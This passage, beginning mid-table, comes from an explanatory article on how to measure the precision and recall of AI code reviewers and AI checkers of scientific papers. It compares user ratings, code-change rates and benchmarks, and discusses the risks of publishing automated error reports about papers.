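| 8 serious bugs that the author ignored | 8 | 0 | 8 |
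| 30 trivial points that the author fixed | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 25 trivial points that the author ignored | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 false alarms on lines that the author changed for another reason | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 false alarms that the author ignored | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | 75% | 47% | 20% |

Most of the comments that led to a change were trivial, and eight of the 53 that didn't were about serious bugs.

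The three precision figures can also move in opposite directions. If the tool's developers filter out all 55 trivial comments, 45 remain, of which 20 are correct, 17 precede a code change and 20 are worth making. The share of comments that are correct falls from 75% to 44%, and the share that precede a code change falls from 47% to 38%, but the share worth making rises from 20% to 44%. A team that tracked only code changes would probably remove the filter, even though it improved the tool.

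### Clicks, replies and closed threads

The easiest way to measure precision is to ask engineers whether each comment was useful. Uber puts "Useful" and "Not Useful" buttons on every comment, and engineers who use the tool mark 75% of its comments as useful. At Atlassian, engineers rarely clicked the equivalent buttons. Clicks probably make a tool look better than it is, because people who have stopped reading its comments don't rate them. OpenAI reports that over 80% of reactions to its reviewer were positive, although authors changed the code after only 52.7% of comments.

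Written replies may be biased the other way, since a developer who agrees can fix the code without replying, while one who disagrees may feel a need to explain. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied replies to CodeRabbit, a popular commercial reviewer, in 239 open-source projects. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments they replied to, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest. But they replied to only 31,073 of 332,693 comments, so the acceptance rate for all comments could be anywhere from 3%, if every comment without a reply was unwelcome, to 94%, if every one was welcome.

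A rejection also doesn't mean the comment was false. Developers rejected 56.2% of the comments about how the code functions, but rejected only 35.8% as invalid, a category that includes redundant and out-of-scope comments as well as false ones. Most of the remaining rejections were about the project's intentions or coding practices.

On GitHub, anyone working on a pull request can usually mark a discussion as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues used this label to compare three agents on 54,713 comments. The resolution rate was 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex. The label can overstate precision, because people also close discussions to tidy up, without fixing anything. It can also understate precision, because developers sometimes accept a comment but don't close the discussion. The researchers found this in 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions they read. The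 developer said the suggestion was incorrect in only 67. Others were about deliberate design choices or postponed work.

### Whether the code changed

Companies tend to prefer evidence from the code itself. Atlassian's main measure of success is its "code resolution rate", the share of comments for which the author changes the lines referred to and resolves the issue in the next commit. In one of the largest deployment studies, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report on a year in which Atlassian's tool posted over 54,000 comments in about 2,000 repositories. The rate was 38.7%, compared with 44.5% for comments by people, although both figures come from a single week at the end of the period. The study can't measure recall in real use because nobody knows how many faults the tool missed.

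The share of comments followed by a code change overstates precision when developers make trivial fixes or change the lines for other reasons. It understates precision when they postpone a fix or decide that a real problem is acceptable. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) makes the narrower point that a later change is evidence of a response to the comment and little else.

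*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) shows how badly a measure can fail if it treats any change to the original line as a fix. In one example, a function should reject every quantity that isn't positive, but it accepts −3. The developer first reformats the line, then blocks negative numbers but not zero, then fixes the problem completely, and finally brings back the error with zero by editing another function. The measure marks the problem resolved after the reformatting and never changes that result. In tests on artificial revision histories, this kind of measure marked as resolved 72.9% of the problems that were still present. The histories were built to contain partial repairs and relapses, so the rate in ordinary projects could be much lower.

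Uber runs its AI code reviewer five more times on the final code, and counts a comment as addressed if none of the runs repeats it. By this measure, authors address 65% of comments. The weakness is that the reviewer checks its own comments. If it makes a comment in only one run out of five on average, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that all five reruns omit it even if the author changed nothing. For a comment it makes in four runs out of five, the chance is 0.03%. If false comments are repeated less consistently than true ones, which seems likely, this method will count many of them as addressed.

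| Tool | What counts as a success | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot | Somebody marked the discussion as resolved | 72.9% |
| Uber's uReview | Five reruns don't repeat the comment | 65% |
| OpenAI's Codex reviewer | The author changed the code in response | 52.7% |
| Atlassian's RovoDev | The lines changed and the issue was resolved in the next commit | 38.7% |
| CodeRabbit | The developer accepted the comment in a reply | 36.4% |

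These figures do not reliably rank the tools. Even the two Codex scores, 52.7% in OpenAI's report and 54.8% in Cynthia and colleagues' study, measure different things and are close only by chance. Each company figure also comes from the tool's own developers.

Any of these rates becomes less informative once a tool's developers optimise for it. Atlassian trained its classifier on earlier comments, labelled by whether they had led to a code change. That should remove a lot of noise, but it also biases the classifier towards comments on problems that authors readily fix. In the example of 100 comments, deleting the eight that reported serious bugs but were ignored by the author would raise the change rate from 47% to 51%.

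### Agreement with human reviewers

Another approach is to treat human reviewers' comments as the correct answers. This gives very low precision, because anything the reviewers didn't mention counts as wrong. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues compared their tool's comments with past human reviews of 1,468 pull requests, and counted a match if two comments made a similar point within ten lines of each other. Only 4% of the tool's comments matched. The comparison has to use changes that people reviewed without the tool, since reviewers have no reason to repeat a problem they can see the AI has already reported.

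Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, found an even larger gap when they asked agents to look for bugs in whole repositories. They took 20 projects as they stood in January 2025 and collected the 2,457 existing bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. None of the ten models they tested had precision above 8.1% or recall above 20.8% against this list. Yet a panel of AI judges rated about 85% of the sampled findings valid, and a person who graded 180 of them mostly agreed with the panel.

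The list was incomplete because the maintainers hadn't finished fixing bugs. Paina and colleagues estimated that a tool that found exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years would still have scored only 26–47%. The incomplete list is only part of the explanation, though, because a similar estimate suggests the maintainers would leave more than two-thirds of the agents' valid bugs unfixed for at least a decade. The 85% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often the agents' findings are correct, but probably a poor estimate of how often they are useful.

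### Known bugs and planted bugs

An evaluator can also show the reviewer a change known to contain a bug. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced bugs that developers had fixed in open-source Python projects back to the pull requests that introduced them. They tested nine systems on 174 of these pull requests. A language model compared the systems' comments with the known bug to measure recall, and judged what share of all comments were useful, which serves as precision.

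The best systems found about a third of the known bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found only 8.1%, although 78.0% of its comments counted as useful. A team that saw only the 78.0% figure would think highly of the tool without knowing that it missed most of the bugs.

"Useful" here includes constructive suggestions about style, a kind of comment that Uber's developers consistently rated poorly, so the 78% figure is closer to a measure of correctness. The judgements are also uncertain. Three AI judges mostly agreed on which systems were better but gave different absolute scores, and when three experienced developers labelled 60 comments, their pairwise agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

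Planted bugs make such a test easier to build, but they may not resemble the bugs developers make. Both kinds of test favour reviewers that make many comments. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) notes that a model can usually improve its score for catching a planted bug by writing a long critique that covers many points. That study had people separately rate nitpicks and bugs the model had made up, which any test of this kind needs to do.

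### Tests that fail until somebody fixes the problem

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, score AI reviewers with automated tests instead of a judge. They turned human review comments into tests that fail on the original change and pass once the problem is fixed. A coding agent revises the change using the AI reviewer's comments, without seeing the tests. Each test that then passes counts as a problem the reviewer found. The benchmark, called c-CRAB, has 234 tests for 184 pull requests. The last two columns below are calculated from the published pass rates.

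| Reviewer | Comments | Pass rate (recall) | Tests passed | Comments per test passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 32.1% | 75 | 18 |
| Devin | 1,344 | 24.8% | 58 | 23 |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 23.1% | 54 | 10 |
| Codex | 324 | 20.1% | 47 | 7 |

Counting a comment as correct only if it led to a passed test would put precision at roughly 4–15%. Two annotators who read 92 of the comments judged 84% useful, meaning that the comment pointed out a valid issue or suggested an improvement. The exact figure is uncertain because those 92 comments came from only six pull requests, but the gap is too large to be due to chance alone.

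The pass rate can also understate recall. In one case, a human reviewer wanted to replace a length-limited text field with an unlimited one. Claude Code flagged the same limit but suggested comparing it with a similar field that allowed more characters. The test checked for the unlimited field, so Claude Code got no credit. About 82% of the tests inspect the text of the code in this way, and the other 18% run it and check what it does. On the tests that run the code, Codex and Claude Code had the same pass rate (38.1%), but Codex made a quarter as many comments.

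Conversely, the coding agent might fix a problem on its own while acting on a vague comment. The human score is 100% by construction, because the researchers dropped every problem that the agent couldn't fix from the human comment.

Companies that sell AI reviewers publish benchmarks too. Augment Code's *We benchmarked 7 AI code review tools on real-world PRs* ranks its own product first, with 65% precision and 55% recall measured against a list of problems worth raising. A vendor that chooses the test can favour itself in many ways without cheating, so those two figures deserve little weight. The results for competitors are a bit more credible: 68% precision and 29% recall for Codex, and 23% and 51% for Claude Code. They fit the pattern in c-CRAB, where Codex also made fewer comments and a smaller share of them were wasted.

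### What security work can borrow

Continuous feedback is the most useful practice to copy. Uber stores each rating with the type of comment, the programming language and the tool's confidence, then adjusts its filters for each combination. A security team could record maintainers' verdicts in the same way, with the reason for each. It would soon see, for example, that a scanner is reliable on memory errors but poor on permission checks.

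The practice of limiting comments in code review also applies to auditing. Atlassian's tool posts an average of 2.1 comments per pull request, and GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* says that Copilot groups repeated instances of one error into a single comment. For an audit of a whole program, the maintainers can similarly set a weekly limit on reports. The tool should queue the remaining findings, since the next one could be serious.

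Alenezi's work suggests rechecking fixes. In his artificial histories, testing each problem only until it first appeared fixed caught none of the relapses. Rerunning the tests whenever the code they depended on changed caught about 80%, with a third fewer test runs than checking every version. Security teams can rerun proofs of concept in the same way.

Acceptance rates don't transfer as well to security work. Authors can often judge a comment on new code in seconds, but they may not know whether an attacker could exploit that code, so a "Not Useful" click is weak evidence against a vulnerability report. Security findings are also too few for fast tuning. Uber's reviewer now posts around 25,000 comments a week, according to AI Engineer (2026), while the November scan of curl produced five confirmed vulnerabilities.

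Uber's practice of suppressing unpopular types of comment would be dangerous for security. Suppose a tool posts 200 warnings about missing permission checks, and only two are right. At 1% precision, that type of warning would be among the first suppressed. But if each warning costs $5 to check and each real fault would cause $10,000 of damage, checking all 200 costs $1,000 and prevents $20,000 of damage, so by the break-even rule the team should keep them.

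## Measuring precision when AI checks scientific papers

An AI system that checks a scientific paper reports faults such as a wrong calculation, a flawed proof, a figure that doesn't match the text, or a conclusion that the paper's evidence doesn't support. In late 2024, for example, news outlets warned that black plastic kitchen utensils contained worrying levels of flame retardants. The study behind the story contained an arithmetic mistake that put one chemical above the safe limit when the true level was ten times below it. Researchers soon showed that an AI model could have spotted the mistake in seconds, according to Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025).

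A reader can often check that kind of finding from the paper alone. Checking a claim against the outside literature also requires finding the relevant sources and reconciling them. Without help, experts in *DeepFact* (2026) were right about only 60.8% of claims whose answers the researchers already knew. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds of re-examining labels that AI systems had challenged.

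### statcheck and its 50,000 public reports

Scientists were arguing about automated error reports well before language models could write them. A simple program called statcheck, for example, checks statistical tests in psychology papers. These papers usually report a test in a fixed format: the test statistic, the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* explains that statcheck recalculates the p-value from the other two numbers and flags an inconsistency if the difference is more than rounding allows. If the recalculated p-value also changes whether the result is statistically significant, the program labels the inconsistency "gross".

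Suppose a paper reports t(28) = 2.00, p = .04. The correct p-value is .055, above the usual threshold of .05, so this is a gross inconsistency.

In August 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a doctoral student at Tilburg University, posted statcheck reports on more than 50,000 papers on PubPeer, a website where people comment on published research. The authors received their reports by automatic email, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. The German Psychological Society (2016) objected that nobody had checked the alleged errors with the authors first, and that a PubPeer report can't be revoked if the error turns out to be a false positive.

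Researchers who run several tests often multiply each p-value by the number of tests, to allow for chance findings. In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), Schmidt pointed out that statcheck can't handle such corrections. For example, z = 2.20 gives p = .028, so an author who ran three tests would correctly report .083, but statcheck would flag this as a gross inconsistency.

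Estimates of statcheck's precision differ widely. The article *statcheck*, by the program's developers, reports that the program detects 85.3–100% of inconsistencies and passes 96–100% of consistent results, depending on the settings. Because most p-values are consistent, even a 4% error rate on them can account for a large share of the flags. In the developers' main scan, *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, statcheck flagged 9.7% of p-values. If its accuracy were at the bottom of both ranges, only about 62% of those flags would be right. Schmidt calculated a precision of 60.4% from the developers' validation data. A separate check on security research, *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020), found a precision of 85%, with five false positives and no misses.

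"No misses" applies only to results that statcheck can read. According to *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results*, statcheck extracted 648 of the 1,120 results in its developers' validation set. The rest were mostly in tables or had extra numbers in the middle. A 2024 critique, *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, adds that almost any oddity in how authors write a result makes the program skip it.

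Hartgerink's scan covered 688,112 results. If statcheck flagged 9.7% of those too, it raised about 67,000 flags. About 10,000 of them would be false if its precision were 85%, and about 26,000 if it were 60%.

### Benchmarks with known errors

Language models can look for many more kinds of error, but testing them requires papers with known errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers with 91 errors. It includes an error only if the paper's own authors admitted it, by replying on PubPeer or withdrawing the paper. This makes the labels reliable but leaves out errors that authors disputed or ignored.

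OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models, with 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision. Those rates imply that it reported roughly 315 findings, nearly four per paper, of which about 19 were correct. Son and colleagues counted every finding outside their list as false. They thought it highly unlikely that the models had found other real errors, and experts who read some of the output saw misunderstandings typical of students. The assumption was probably tolerable for early 2025 models, but it gets worse as models improve, as it does with incomplete lists of software faults.

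Later work on SPOT has concentrated on recall. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) found that a single call to a model now catches more than half of SPOT's 29 equation and proof errors in mathematics and computer science.

Inserting errors into papers removes the need to search for admitted ones or rely on retraction notices, which often don't identify the exact error. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used models to rewrite passages in recent machine-learning papers so that a central claim no longer held, which gave 713 paper-error pairs. GPT-5 located the inserted error in 39.1% of them when it could name ten passages, and in 19.2% when it could name three. With only one known error per paper, ten guesses can't score above 10% precision, so this too is a test of recall.

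Recall has risen quickly since. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested models on errors in economics papers, and the best detection rate rose from around 30% to 99% in eighteen months. The 99% is for papers with a single error, and recall drops when there are several. Their precision figures come from an older model, so they don't apply to the one that reached 99%.

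In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from the papers. He didn't measure false positives.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues did measure them in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026). They planted 357 errors in 30 new papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning (ML), and also ran each reviewer on the original papers. The table compares their system, Skepthical, with GPT-5.5 under two prompts.

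| Reviewer | Errors detected, astrophysics | Errors detected, ML | Flags judged false, astrophysics | Flags judged false, ML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9% |

On the ML papers, the detailed prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9, but it reduced total flags proportionally more, from 131 to 69, so precision fell.

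These false-alarm rates are probably too low, because a model first discarded hedged remarks and ambiguous flags didn't count as false. Software and panels of models judged the flags, and no person checked their verdicts. Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematics flags, including Skepthical's. Its verdicts matter a lot because mathematics produced half of all the false positives. Across the leading systems, the module rejected 30% of mathematics flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, and some of those rejections could be mistakes.

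A checker that raises no false alarms on planted errors may still raise many on ordinary papers. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a checker that found 67 of 68 planted citation and cross-reference errors with no false positives. Its full set of checks produced 1,755 findings in 27 real papers. Of these, 1,334 concerned whether a cited work exists, and many were false alarms because the tool's title search had failed to find the work.

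### Scanning published papers

In the largest scan with a human check, described in *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 papers from leading AI venues. One model call listed objective mistakes, and a second removed false positives and marked mistakes that might be substantive. The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one mistake in 99.2% of papers.

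The researchers then read all 316 findings in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. The checker's recall was 60.0% on 90 errors that the researchers planted in five of their own papers. Many false alarms came from converting the PDF to text. In one paper, the conversion lost a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as wrong.

The 83.2% precision figure comes from reviewers who had built the tool and written the study. They drew the 60 papers only from those with a possible substantive mistake, about 27% of the total, so precision on the other papers is unknown. The checker also reported more mistakes per NeurIPS paper over time, from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, but nobody measured its precision year by year, so the size of any real increase is uncertain.

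A verdict on a whole paper is much less informative than a list of specific findings. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three models whether articles contained "clear errors". One reported errors in almost every article, and another in over 90% of the articles in six of eight journals. A manual check of some claimed errors found that some were wrong and others were correct but minor, such as a missing decimal point. If nearly every paper contains a small error, a tool that always answers "yes" will have high precision even though it is useless.

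In November 2026, a widely shared post announced that its author had used Claude Opus 5.5 to find 872 "major errors" in astrophysics papers. According to *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026), the project screened 50,000 papers for problems such as plagiarism and chatbot text but checked only 659 in detail. Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few of the findings. The first concerned a claim that simulations agreed with observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, so he did not consider it an error.

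Torrey chose papers he knew, so his verdicts don't give a precision for the whole list. If astrophysicists had judged a random sample of 100 of the 872 entries before the announcement, they could have estimated the list's precision to within about ten percentage points.

### Slips and errors that change the conclusion

The black plastic study showed that a small error can have large consequences.
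An obvious error may also have no consequences at all. Bianchi and colleagues describe a paper that gives 500 optimisation steps in the text but 1,000 in a table, a discrepancy that both the checker and the reviewer called minor. In another paper, a mistake in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

The reviewers considered 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive. Precision is therefore 83% for "a real mistake" but 27% (86 out of 316) for "a real and substantive mistake". Precision for mistakes that change a conclusion is lower still, because the definition of "substantive" included anything likely to confuse a typical reader. For example, one "substantive" mistake was that a paper overstated a dataset's size a hundredfold.

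The checker marked 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive, and the reviewers agreed on 62 of them. It doesn't seem to have inflated severity as security tools do, though it did not mark 24 others that the reviewers thought important. The researchers also disagreed among themselves about which mistakes were substantive.

Other studies use cruder measures of severity. statcheck labels an error "gross" when the recalculated p-value falls on the other side of .05. This is objective, but the p-value may belong to a side result. In the developers' scan, 1.4% of p-values had gross errors, about one in seven of those flagged. Son and colleagues treated a retraction as more serious than a published correction, which gave 32 severe errors and 59 milder ones, but the choice between the two also depends on what the authors and the journal were willing to do. Zubeldia and colleagues graded errors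 from "subtle" to "blatant", which mostly describes how visible they are, and a subtle sign error could do more damage than percentages that obviously add up to more than 100.

For mathematics, the most useful distinction is between a false theorem and a true theorem with a faulty proof. *KAPPA* (2026) separates the two by giving a counterexample to a false theorem and a repair for a faulty proof.

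### Who confirms an error, and how long it takes

| Source of truth | Main weakness | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author's admission | Authors may deny the error or not reply | A day in a fast case |
| Retraction or correction | Rare, and the notice may not name the error | Often never happens |
| Independent expert | Experts make mistakes and disagree about importance | Minutes for a counterexample, weeks for every proof in a paper |
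| Machine-checked proof | Covers only what somebody has translated correctly | Eight days for one paper |

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model and withdrew three of them for errors within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Authors of older papers have less reason to correct errors quickly. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) writes that journals rarely publish corrections and that experts often know about mistakes nobody has written down. The absence of a correction is therefore weak evidence that an AI-reported finding is false.

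Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen papers in his own research areas. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five, though five out of five is compatible with a true precision as low as 57%. He could confirm them quickly because a flag such as "Lemma 3.2 fails for n = 2" takes minutes to verify. One flag was about a proof in his own 2023 paper, which his co-author had questioned months earlier.

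A proof checker such as Lean settles whether a proof is valid, but people or models first have to translate the paper into formal language, and they can make mistakes. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), AI audits of 50 translated papers found nothing mathematically significant in 32, missing assumptions (mostly trivial) in 7 of the original papers, and mistakes in 11 of the translations. Attributing every problem to the papers would have given a precision of 39% (7 of 18).

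*KAPPA* found every published error with no false alarms, but it was tested on only three papers, which the researchers chose because they knew the corrections. The eight-day case is *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), whose author had GPT-5.6-Sol translate nearly the whole paper into Lean. The translation exposed gaps that several AI reviews had missed. But comparing it with the manuscript showed that part of the main theorem still depended on assumptions the paper hadn't made. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) reduces this risk by asking the author whenever a statement has more than one reading.

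For most findings, having an expert check a specific objection is the best compromise. A full formal proof makes sense when the result is important and the objection is hard to settle.

### Going public

A false report about a program mainly wastes a maintainer's time, but a false public report about a paper can also damage somebody's reputation. If Bianchi and colleagues had posted all of the approximately 11,600 findings from their 2,500 papers, roughly 2,000 would have been false at their measured precision. If the mistakes were spread at random, more than half of the papers would have received at least one false report.

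People with a bad record are especially exposed to false accusations. Researchers asked 21 chatbots to identify the retracted papers of a scientist with an exceptional number of retractions. On average, the chatbots wrongly listed almost 18% of his unretracted papers as retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*.

Hartgerink defended his mass posting, saying that publishing only overall results wouldn't have brought psychology the same immediate benefits, and he told Pesquisa FAPESP that false positives didn't undermine this aim. Readers do need to know which papers have problems, but checking papers before publication provides most of that benefit without public accusations. Since 2017, the publisher PsychOpen has run statcheck on accepted articles and asked authors to correct any inconsistencies before publication.

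For papers already in print, the evaluator should have someone in the field check each finding, then send it privately to the authors with its exact location and the evidence. Authors may ignore a private report while others build on the error, so it helps to state a deadline, as in security disclosure. After the deadline, the evaluator can publish the expert-confirmed findings that affect a conclusion, along with any reply. Castillo-Ramirez suggests linking each paper to a public record of which mistakes people have reported, confirmed and fixed.

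Authors' replies are also data, but they are biased because authors have a reason to deny serious errors and little reason to deny typos. An evaluator can publish how many findings authors admitted, disputed and left unanswered, and have independent experts judge the disputed findings and a random sample of the unanswered ones.
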